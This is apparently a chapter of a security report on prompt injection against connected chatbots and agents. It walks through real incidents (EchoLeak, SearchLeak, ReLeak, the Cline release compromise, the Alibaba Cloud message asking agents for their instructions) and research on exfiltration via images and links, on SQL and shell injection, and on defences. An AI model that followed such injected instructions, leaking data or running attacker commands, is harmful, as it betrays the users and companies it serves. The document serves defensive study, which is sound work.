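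The Salesforce thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. On 9 August, the thief also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

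Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The intruder used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of these cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

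The breach resembles the theft of a password, because Salesforce received genuine tokens from someone who had no right to hold them. The thief didn't need to inject text or manipulate the chatbot, so better resistance to injection would have made no difference. The chatbot's permissions still determined how much the thief could take. A token that could only create new support cases would not have let the thief read the old ones. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *LLM in the Middle* that systems built on language models face the threats to ordinary software as well as new ones.

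Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, replaced its credentials, reduced privileges and restored the service on 16 September. CyberScoop reported that month that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or obtained the tokens from AWS. In its closing summary, Mandiant added that the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied secrets and code, but it didn't explain how the intruder first got in.

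### Demonstrations and repaired flaws

Most public cases of prompt injection are researchers' demonstrations. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies six that worked against real systems. In one, the researchers wrote a public GitHub issue (a report of a problem for programmers to fix) that looked legitimate but contained an injection. When a user asked an agent to deal with the issue, data leaked from a repository. In another, the injection was in a Skill, a package of instructions that the user had accepted as trustworthy.

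In August 2026, the security firm Adversa demonstrated an attack on xAI's Grok that sent data to an outside server after a user asked the chatbot to summarise a web page. The firm told The Hacker News, a security news site, that eight of its 20 attempts since June had succeeded. xAI had no patch at the time, and Adversa reported no criminal use of the attack.

These demonstrations show that all four conditions can hold at once in a real product, but not how often attackers exploit them, because a researcher chooses the target, prepares the account and can keep trying.

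Companies sometimes fix a flaw before anyone is known to have abused it, as Microsoft did in 2025 with EchoLeak in its Copilot assistant. Published counts can mix these cases with real attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) lists flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which both companies patched. The machine-written entry classes them as an "incident" because someone had exploited them in practice and extracted data. A researcher's successful test would also fit that description, so such entries can't all be counted as thefts.

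### Attacks seen in use

Injections are already common on the public web, though most have little to do with stealing data. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases and variations. With additional results from two search services for internet-connected systems, they confirmed about 15,300 injections. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections found in the main web collection, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for only 1.8%. Some operators wanted to promote themselves or protect their content, and others wanted to identify or disrupt visiting bots. The most common instruction was to produce random numbers.

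The researchers then ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of tests when they received plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure.

Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after its own search of the web. It found a few attempts to steal data, which were less sophisticated than published research attacks. Other pages tried to make an agent delete its user's files, but Google thought this was unlikely to work. But it also found that injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

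A provider that customers have reason to trust can also inject hostile text into an AI agent's context. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool sometimes returned an error message addressed to the AI agent using it. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the message asked for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions, among other things. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no known case of an agent complying or of access resulting. Alibaba Cloud called the message a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts.

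The clearest case of unauthorised access involves Cline, a coding agent whose developers used a Claude-based agent to sort issues submitted on GitHub. The AI Incident Database records that an unknown attacker reportedly used prompt injection against the sorting agent, then tampered with a store of temporary build files to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, also concludes that the attacker used prompt injection. It found that the attacker had noticed a security researcher's test of the flaw before the researcher was ready to publish it.

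On 17 February 2026, the attacker released a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the attacker used a stolen publishing token. Cline replaced the release and revoked the token after about eight hours. It said that OpenClaw was a legitimate program and that the rest of the release was unchanged, and it found no evidence that users' data had been exposed. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of compromised machines may be lower, since one machine can download a release more than once.

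Anyone could submit an issue to Cline, but only its developers should have been able to publish a release, which wasn't part of the sorting agent's job either. The attacker went from submitting an issue to publishing a release through the build system. An estimate of *C* therefore has to include any credentials an attacker could reach through the chatbot, and whatever those credentials permit. If it covers only the tools on the developer's list, it can be far too low.

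This record leaves out attacks in which AI was the attacker's tool, because that doesn't mean anyone hijacked a victim's chatbot. For example, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an AI agent sought cloud credentials and that related attacks obtained them at two companies.

### What under-reporting could hide

The Drift breach gives some idea of how many victims stay silent. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. A Google analyst put the number of known victims at 700 or more, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. Only about 3% of known victims had therefore come forward publicly, although the breach was international news. We can't apply the same percentage to prompt injection, but a short list of public victims is weak evidence that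 there are few victims.

A victim may also not know that it has been breached. Cloudflare learned of its breach from Salesforce and Salesloft six days after the thief had copied its data. The thief had deleted the record of the copying job, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the attack from other logs. An injection can be harder to spot because the chatbot's usual account makes a permitted request. A database log may show that the helpdesk chatbot read record 217, but not that a stranger's email prompted it. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Without such logs, a company may be unable to tell an injection from an ordinary mistake.

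Both web searches could miss injections because they relied on known wording to find candidates, and Google's also excluded most social media. Neither covered private email, internal documents or support tickets, which many connected chatbots read. An attacker who wanted one company's records would have more reason to email an injection to that company than to post one on a public page.

Publicity can exaggerate the threat, because security firms have a commercial reason to announce every successful demonstration. Public evidence up to late 2026 shows that attackers have used prompt injection to gain real access, as at Cline. The known damage is much smaller than that from the stolen Drift tokens, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the number of other cases.

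## How data leaves through a chatbot

Many of the attacks that researchers demonstrate on connected chatbots aim at *data exfiltration*, moving data out of a system to someone who isn't entitled to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says this theft requires a chatbot that can access private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it, because removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

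A museum chatbot that can read only opening hours and exhibition texts cannot leak private data. An office assistant that can read a mailbox has access to both private data and text from outsiders, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. A successful injection can then steal data if the assistant also has a way to send it out.

A single tool can expose an AI agent to untrusted text, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, through which an agent could read public issues written by strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes containing that code.

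### Why chatbots have outward channels

Developers add most outward channels for ordinary reasons. The online shop's chatbot might give a customer a link to the carrier's tracking page, with her parcel number in the address so the page shows the right parcel. When she clicks, her browser sends the address to the carrier's server, which can record it. Browsers do this whatever the address contains, so if a hijacked chatbot puts private data in a link to an attacker's server, the attacker receives the data when she clicks.

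| Outward channel | Ordinary purpose | When the data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | Taking the reader to a source | When the user clicks |
| Image in an answer | Showing a photo, logo or chart | When the browser displays the answer |
| Web request by a tool | Looking up current information | When software carries out the tool call |
| Email or chat message | Replying to people | When the chatbot sends it, or when someone opens it |
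| Shared file or online form | Working with people elsewhere | When the chatbot saves or submits it |

Images are more dangerous than links because browsers load them without a click. Browsers do this because a shop page with forty photos would be unusable if the customer had to approve each one.

Developers therefore often restrict where images may come from. A web page can include a *content security policy*, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other material. The browser enforces the list regardless of what the model writes. But the list only helps if an attacker can't receive data through any address on it, and developers have often misjudged which addresses are safe.

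Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes several cases where data could leak through web addresses that a chatbot was allowed to contact. In January 2026, researchers showed that the assistant in the email app Superhuman could leak dozens of messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The app's list of allowed addresses included a Google address where anyone can set up a form and collect what is submitted. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. In the same month, PromptArmor showed that Anthropic's Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. In another case, researchers bought a domain that Salesforce had left on its list after the registration expired, and received customer data there. Salesforce then corrected the list and restricted the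 links its agent could produce.

Two features that look harmless separately can also leak data when combined. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send email without the user's approval if the user was the only recipient, and the user's mail program loaded external images in those messages. In May 2026, Willison reported that data could leave when the user opened such a message.

### EchoLeak

The best documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

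An outsider needed only to email an employee, from any address. The email contained text but no malicious program. The outsider had no access to Copilot, but the employee could use it to search her mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal sites.

The email had no effect until she asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot then had the outsider's text and the company's data in the same context. It became a confused deputy, using her authority to follow the outsider's hidden instructions, and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. When her browser requested the image, the data reached the outsider's server.

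Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. In Ravia's account, however, the employee's own question brings the email into the context, so an employee who never used Copilot would not have triggered the attack.

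According to Ravia, the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the retrieved documents and the names of the user and the company. The context held only part of the data Copilot could reach, but the attacker could instruct the model to select the most sensitive item without knowing what was there.

Four layers of protection failed:

- a detector that should have kept injected instructions from reaching the model
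- a filter that should have removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers
- the content security policy, which should have stopped the browser from sending data to an unknown server
- Copilot's references to its sources, which should have shown the employee that an outsider's email had contributed to the answer

The detector had to recognise hostile wording, which is difficult for the reasons David C gives. The filter and the policy were ordinary software rules, and both had gaps. Microsoft's list of approved addresses included a Microsoft service that could forward requests to an outside server. The data still got out even though the browser enforced the list correctly, much as Tymshare's operating system had correctly checked the compiler's permissions. Ravia knew of no setting a customer could have changed to prevent it.

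Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. The score is high partly because the attacker needed no account and the victim didn't have to do anything unusual. CVSS scores reflect what a flaw would allow, regardless of actual losses.

The repair took about five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very slow for a flaw of this kind, and that part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new type of attack to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

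Aim knew of no customers harmed by attackers, and Microsoft said the flaw had affected none. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it was also in the best position to look for earlier attacks because it ran both Copilot and the service that passed the data on.

Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration" from a production system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. His earliest example is ChatGPT in April 2023. Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text makes the model use data from elsewhere in its context, but Willison sees no need for a new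 term.

Willison is right that the method was familiar. Reddy and Gujral draw too sharp a contrast, because EchoLeak has no known victims either. Ravia makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak had neither of the limits seen in the earlier demonstrations, where the user had to point the chatbot at a hostile document or the attacker could extract only very restricted data.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

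A year later, *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), by the security firm Varonis, showed that data could still leave Microsoft 365 Copilot in a similar way. The attack targeted the version of Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim had to click a link, but The Next Web noted that link filters were unlikely to flag it because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then treated text in the link as the victim's request, searched the data the victim was allowed to see and sent some of it out through an image.

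Training a model to rank its sources does little against this attack, because the attacker's text reaches the model as if the user had typed it.

Two more layers then failed. One should have stopped the browser from treating Copilot's answer as part of the web page. The other was again the list of approved image addresses, and this time the approved service that passed the data on was Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Varonis advises companies to review every approved address whose server fetches material from elsewhere on request, and developers to make an answer safe before the browser displays any of it.

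Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives CVSS scores of 6.5 (medium) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. The need for a click probably explains part of the difference from EchoLeak, since CVSS lowers the score when the victim has to act. It does not reduce the harm to a victim whose login code has leaked. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, confirms that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and mentions no reports of active attacks.

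In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, Aim's research department, announced three more attacks on Copilot. The team was by then part of the security company Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the attacks as zero-click routes for data exfiltration, one year after EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email, and the user did not have to open it. The user's next suitable request to Copilot brought the email into the context.

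| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| What the attacker sent | An email | A link to a genuine Microsoft address | An email |
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot normally | Click the link | Use Copilot normally |
| How the data left | Image | Image | Image, link to a saved file, or code |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By 15 June 2026 | September to November 2026 |
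| Known abuse | None | None | None |

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates the three fixes to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. It also reports that the closed environment where Copilot can run code did not block outgoing traffic, contrary to Copilot's documentation.

After Microsoft's first repair, Copilot still read outsiders' text alongside private data, and researchers found other ways to get the data out. The list of approved addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, which SearchLeak used a year later. One of the ReLeak attacks also sent data through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's Brazilian report *ReLeak* (2026). Microsoft didn't fix any of the ReLeak attacks until three months after Varonis had published SearchLeak, so warnings about Bing had not led it to close every route through the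 service.

The later attacks also used methods that EchoLeak did not. SearchLeak delivered its instructions through a link, and ReLeak sent data out through saved files and code as well as images. Closing the image channel completely would have stopped EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but only one of the three attacks in ReLeak.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes other flaws that leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which were reported in 2025 and have since been patched. Varonis disclosed three Copilot flaws in 2026, of which SearchLeak was the second. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes the third, which the firm reported in December 2025 and Microsoft patched on 18 August 2026.

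*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the ReLeak researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato and Varonis both sell security products, and a growing number of discoveries may partly reflect more people looking. Still, the two companies demonstrated these attacks on a product that Microsoft had already repaired and was defending in several layers, so the record doesn't support the idea that EchoLeak was a single mistake.

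### Would closing every outward channel be enough?

If a chatbot has no outward channel, an injection can't send its data to an outsider, even if the model follows hostile instructions. Willison thinks this channel is usually the easiest of the three requirements to remove, and says vendors closed it to fix most of the leaks he has collected.

It is hard to find every channel through which a chatbot can leak data. Anything the chatbot does that an outsider can observe, even whether it opens a certain web page, can serve as a yes-or-no signal. Each signal carries very little data, but a thief may not need much. Twenty are enough to convey a six-digit login code, which is one of a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

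An exception to a security restriction can let data leak, as happened with Anthropic's web tool for Claude. Anthropic didn't let Claude compose web addresses, which blocks the simplest way of sending data in them. Claude could open only addresses that the user had entered or that its search tool had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used the exception for linked pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that exception.

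That repair makes research harder, because following links is a normal part of it. If Claude reads a page that links to the original report, it can no longer open the link directly and has to find the report through a search or ask the user for the address. When Anthropic released the tool for developers in 2025, it already warned of a remaining risk and recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

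Closing every outward channel would make the chatbot much less useful. An office assistant without these channels can't send an email, look up a train time or share a file with a client. If the developer removes links and outside images, it also can't take the user to a source or show her a supplier's photo. It can still search and summarise her documents, which is enough for some jobs. A law firm might accept these limits for confidential case files, but few people would accept them in an email assistant.

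Developers can close the channels selectively by approving a short list of destinations or by asking the user before the chatbot sends anything. Some architectures track data and block a channel only when private data might leave through it. Another approach, recommended by Reddy and Gujral, is to keep outsiders' emails apart from internal documents in the context. They report that Microsoft added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work, but acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. For example, if a client emails a new delivery date, an assistant that can't read the email will give the old one.

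Data can also leave through the user. A chatbot that can only display text may still show a false message asking the user to paste a document into an outside website. This is harder for the attacker than using an image that loads automatically, because the user can refuse, but restricting the chatbot's own connections does not prevent it.

### Damage without an outward channel

Closing the channels through which data leaves protects its secrecy but doesn't prevent a hijacked chatbot from changing or deleting it. In one of Willison's examples, an email tells an assistant to forward password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. If the assistant can't send email, the forwarding fails, but the deletion may still succeed. An injection can do similar damage on an isolated military network if hostile text gets in.

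Suppose the broadband company lets its helpdesk chatbot edit customers' records. An outsider's text could make the chatbot cancel contracts or replace addresses without sending anything out. The outsider might never learn whether the attack worked, but a vandal or a competitor may not need to know. If the chatbot could edit suppliers' bank details, the outsider could profit, because the company's accounts department would later send the money to the outsider's account.

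Deleted records are often easier to deal with than altered ones. Someone is likely to notice a missing contract, and the company can restore it from a backup. An altered bank account number can go unnoticed until a supplier complains, and by then the backups may contain the wrong number too.

An attacker can also alter the chatbot's memory. United Nations University reports that a web page could use CoSnitch to plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. These instructions could steer later answers or make real security warnings seem harmless. They remained after the user changed passwords or devices, and the only reliable way to remove them was to review and reset the memory by hand.

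## How generated text becomes executed code

A chatbot's answer can do damage before anyone reads it if other software runs part of it as code. OWASP, a software security organisation, includes *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* in its list of ten major risks of language models. The entry covers software that passes a model's output to another program without checking it properly.

Web pages are written in HTML, a language that can carry scripts (small programs for the browser to run) as well as text. If the chatbot's answer contains a script and the online shop's website inserts the answer into a page unchanged, the customer's browser runs the script. Similarly, a database will run an answer that forms a valid query, and an operating system's command line, or shell, will run one that forms a valid command.

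This route can give an attacker more access than the chatbot's tools allow. A script in a web page runs with the permissions of whoever is viewing the page, and a command runs with the permissions of the account that runs the chatbot's software. Both can happen even if the developer gave the model no tools.

### Code that runs by design and by oversight

Many chatbots run code to answer requests. If a sales manager asks for a chart of revenue by region, the model writes a short program, and other software runs it to draw the chart. Careful developers run such programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, connections and computing time a program can use. One common kind is a container, which developers can create with software such as Docker. A container runs on a computer called the host.

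Every user of a product like this may have the chatbot run a program. Doing so becomes an attack if the program, for example, reaches another customer's files or escapes to the host. Readers therefore need to know where the code ran to judge a report of "code execution" in a chatbot.

Other software runs an outsider's code only because a programmer overlooked something. Microsoft (2026) found such a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. A single prompt opened the calculator on the computer running the agent, a harmless demonstration that an attacker could run other programs there. According to Microsoft's official record, CVE-2026-26030, the flaw is in a feature meant only to pick out matching entries from stored data.

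How far an attack spreads depends heavily on the sandbox. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested data agents, which answer questions by querying databases and running programs. They tried to hijack each of four open-source agents 150 times, using text planted in the data or typed by a user. One agent, DB-GPT, ran generated code in a Docker container, where 17 attacks took effect but none reached the host. On the other three agents, 4, 7 and 14 attacks reached the host, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. Some of these attacks could set up scheduled tasks that kept repeating the attacker's actions.

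Yet the attacks succeeded most often against DB-GPT. About 41% of attempts had some unauthorised effect on it, compared with 23% to 37% for the other agents. Its sandbox protected the host, but code inside a sandbox can still read any data the developer has put there. It can also send that data out if the sandbox allows outgoing connections, as Copilot's did in the ReLeak attacks.

### From a question to a database query

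As early as March 2023, Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues expected skilled attackers to exploit chatbots that look up answers in a database or start extra cloud servers on request. Their warning appeared in *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a review of what language models meant for Swiss cyber-defence. They compared the danger to SQL injection, but pointed out that in a conversational system the user's text is already the command.

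They advised prohibiting such chatbots from controlling or diagnosing critical physical systems, and from any use that might expose critical non-public information. Companies that used them elsewhere would need tools to verify the generated queries, tight control over access to the model, and logs that trigger immediate alerts.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2025), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues showed that the warning about databases was justified. They did the work in 2023, two years before a software engineering conference published it. They built a job-listings website with a chatbot, using version 0.0.189 of LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software. LangChain gave the model the user's question and a description of the database. The model wrote an SQL query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer.

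The chatbot's database account could read and change every table. The model's instructions were the only safeguard against misuse by website visitors, and LangChain's default instructions didn't forbid any harmful actions. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the model, a user could read other people's details, change them or delete a whole table by asking the chatbot. Each attack worked in all 30 trials.

The researchers then instructed the model never to change the database and, separately, to return only the current user's records. For each rule, they found wording that bypassed it in every trial. They also planted text in a job advert, which the chatbot read when another user asked about vacancies. In one attack, the chatbot told that user there were no jobs. In another, a chatbot that could run several queries per question changed someone's email address to the attacker's, which could let the attacker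 take over the account.

The researchers tried seven models, and five could reliably run both versions of the chatbot: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 and the open model Vicuna. Nearly all the attacks worked on these five. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the researchers couldn't get it to change the email address. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the address, but then mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating it. The researchers think these two models had trouble following the complicated instructions and had not detected the attack.

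They tested four defences on an online bookshop with about two million reviews. The first was a database account that could only read, which stopped every attempt to change data. It did nothing for secrecy, so for that they wrote a program that rewrites each query before the database runs it. Applied to the shop in the earlier examples, it would take the query

```
SELECT item FROM orders
```

and turn it into

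```
SELECT item FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_orders
```

Customer 5 then gets only her own orders, whatever query the model wrote. Rewriting each query took about two milliseconds. The study treats permissions as applying to whole tables, but its database, PostgreSQL, can also restrict access by row, which would have much the same effect as rewriting.

The third defence put the user's data into the context in advance, so the chatbot didn't need to query for it. This becomes expensive when there is a lot of data. The fourth was a second model that checked the query results for injections. It added about 0.4 seconds and caught the planted text, but an attack might work on that model too. Together, the four defences stopped all the attacks in the study. The study didn't include new attacks designed to get around them, so the result is the strongest evidence for the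 first two defences, which ordinary software enforces.

### Database chatbots since 2023

Simple attacks like those from 2023 now work less often. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tried similar techniques in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, without success against the newer models in their tests.

But the software has also become more powerful. The LangChain chatbot could only run SQL, and its simpler version ran one query per question. A data agent may plan a long series of queries and write Python programs to analyse the results. Text planted in a database can therefore end up in a program as well as a query, and the damage can spread beyond the database.

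Wang and colleagues ran DB-GPT with four different models. For each model, they made 25 attempts to get planted SQL into its queries and 25 to get planted code into its programs:

| Model used in DB-GPT | Success with planted SQL | Success with planted code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% |

Any unauthorised effect counted as a success, even one limited to a single answer, so the success rates aren't comparable with those from 2023. GPT-5.2 was the most resistant to planted code but the least resistant to planted SQL, so changing the model can reduce one risk and increase another. Newer models would probably do better, as they have in other injection tests.

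The researchers also tested two commercial services in May 2026. Databricks Genie Code blocked all 50 attempts with planted SQL or code. Google's BigQuery agent, which runs only SQL, failed to block 24% of attempts with planted SQL. The Databricks agent often cited a policy when it refused, and the researchers conclude that such policies should stay in the context throughout a session. But Databricks also restricted which data the agent could reach, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

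Many data agents still connect to the database through a shared account that can read data the user is not allowed to see. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey from November 2026, still recommends read-only access and checks on generated queries, much as Pedro and colleagues did. It also calls for a sandbox wherever an agent can run Python.

### From an ordinary account to an administrator's

Companies sometimes hire a "red team" to attack their own systems. In June 2026, the security company Quarkslab described how its red team started with a low-privileged account on a customer's website and used the chatbot to take over an administrator's account. The team attacked the customer's live system, but publicly demonstrated the method on a mock medical assistant to protect the customer's identity.

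The chatbot only had to repeat text that the team gave it, in the team's own conversation. The rest of the attack depended on four mistakes in the website:

| What the website trusted | What this allowed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | A script in the answer ran in the reader's browser | Check every answer and convert it to plain text before display |
| Scripts in the page, because its content security policy was too weak | The browser did not block the script | Set a strict policy |
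| Those scripts with the login cookie, the token that keeps a user logged in | The script could copy the cookie | Make the cookie unreadable to scripts |
| Any logged-in user who had a conversation's address | Other users could open the team's conversation | Have the server check who may open it |

When an administrator opened the conversation, the script ran in the administrator's browser and sent the login cookie to the team. The team could then use the website as that administrator and control the whole platform, even though the chatbot never had administrator privileges.

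Each mistake would have been less serious alone. Without the last, the script would have run only in the team's own browser. Without the first, users could still have read each other's conversations, a serious problem on a medical website, but the team couldn't have used those conversations to run a script. Quarkslab considers the first mistake the most important to fix. A more cautious model might have refused to repeat the script, but all four remedies work whatever the model does.

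### Old web flaws and their cures

Web developers have known these four remedies for years, which supports the view that unsafe handling of model output is an old problem. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian examined eight kinds of web attack and similarly found that the flaw is usually in software that already checked its input too little, and the model gives attackers a way to reach it. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match nine of OWASP's ten risks to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, though they argue that language models make many of the old attacks worse.

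Long-standing defences work well when the developer knows in advance what form the output should take. A customer never needs the chatbot's answer to run as a script, so the website can display every answer as plain text. If an order number always has six digits, software can reject anything else.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested the risk of leaving such a check to the model. They built a concert-ticket chatbot with a tool that fetched any web address the model supplied, including administration pages that the public couldn't reach. In direct attacks, Llama 3.3 fetched what the attacker wanted in all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Listing the permitted addresses in the model's instructions stopped the direct attacks on every model, but a planted concert review still got Llama 3.3 to open a private page in all ten attempts. The researchers recommend that the model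 only choose an event and that ordinary software build the address, so an injected instruction can't select a private page.

Database queries are harder to check. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output, but these protect a fixed command from the values put into it, so they don't help when the model writes the whole command. Software can still refuse queries that change data or access forbidden tables. A developer could also write every query in advance and let the model choose among them, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that the developer would have to predict all the data that future tasks might need.

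Even a query that passes every check can cause harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Both totals are permitted, but subtracting one from the other reveals what that person paid. In another of their tests, a read-only query made an agent unresponsive for 30 minutes by combining two tables of 13.8 million rows each. To prevent these attacks, a system must limit what a user can learn over a whole session and how long a query may run.

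Checking output is least reliable when a product is designed to run commands. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, recorded such a case in *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026). MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents, includes a tool that runs shell commands. The software checked each command against a list of forbidden patterns before running it, but the list missed some dangerous commands. An attacker could therefore plant text in a document and make the agent run commands with its own account's permissions. The attacker might then steal data, alter system files or move on to other computers.

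CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 but had received no reply or patch when it published the record on 2 March. *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), the entry for the flaw from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists versions up to 1.6.0rc1 as affected and gives a severity score of 6.5, or medium. The damage depends largely on which account the owner uses to run the agent, and a general score can't reflect that.

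CERT/CC advises replacing the list of forbidden patterns with a list of permitted commands. That suits an agent that needs only a few commands, such as one that checks disk space. A coding agent has to install software, change files and run programs it has just written, so a list that allowed all this would allow most attacks too. The same command to delete a folder can come from a user's request or from an injection. CERT/CC therefore also recommends sandboxing the agent or giving it only the privileges it needs.

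*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers it impractical for users to approve each step a data agent takes, because every question and query adds more approval requests. It notes that SQL needs less isolation than Python, since SQL can do less and the database can enforce access rights. For Python, it suggests hiding the database's contents from the model that writes the program. Text planted in the data then can't influence the code, but the model also can't adapt the code to irregularities in the data, such as dates in mixed formats.

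## Cloud: shared accounts, connectors and logs

Many connected chatbots run in the cloud, where a company rents computing power, storage and often the model itself from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Thousands of users may then share one service identity. Connectors, ready-made links to other services, can give the same model access to mail, files and databases. The provider also hosts many customers, or *tenants*, on shared machines and has to keep them separate. The provider and customer divide the security work, so each may assume the other has done a particular task.

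### The user's permissions or a shared account

A chatbot can act with its user's permissions, known as delegated access, or it can have its own account. Microsoft draws this distinction in its guidance for Agent 365, a service for managing agents. An agent with its own account can reach only what people have shared with it.

Suppose a company gives its 500 employees an office chatbot:

| | Each user's own permissions | One broad shared account |
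|---|---|---|
| An employee types an injection | The employee gains no new access | The employee can reach whatever the account can |
| An outsider's text enters an employee's conversation | The outsider can reach what that employee can | The outsider can reach whatever the account can |
| The company checks the database log | It shows the employee's name, even if she didn't want the data | It shows the chatbot's name, but not who asked |

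When a chatbot has delegated access, as in EchoLeak, the damage an outsider can do depends on whose conversation their text enters. A trainee may be able to open a few folders, while the company's cloud administrator may be able to delete every server.

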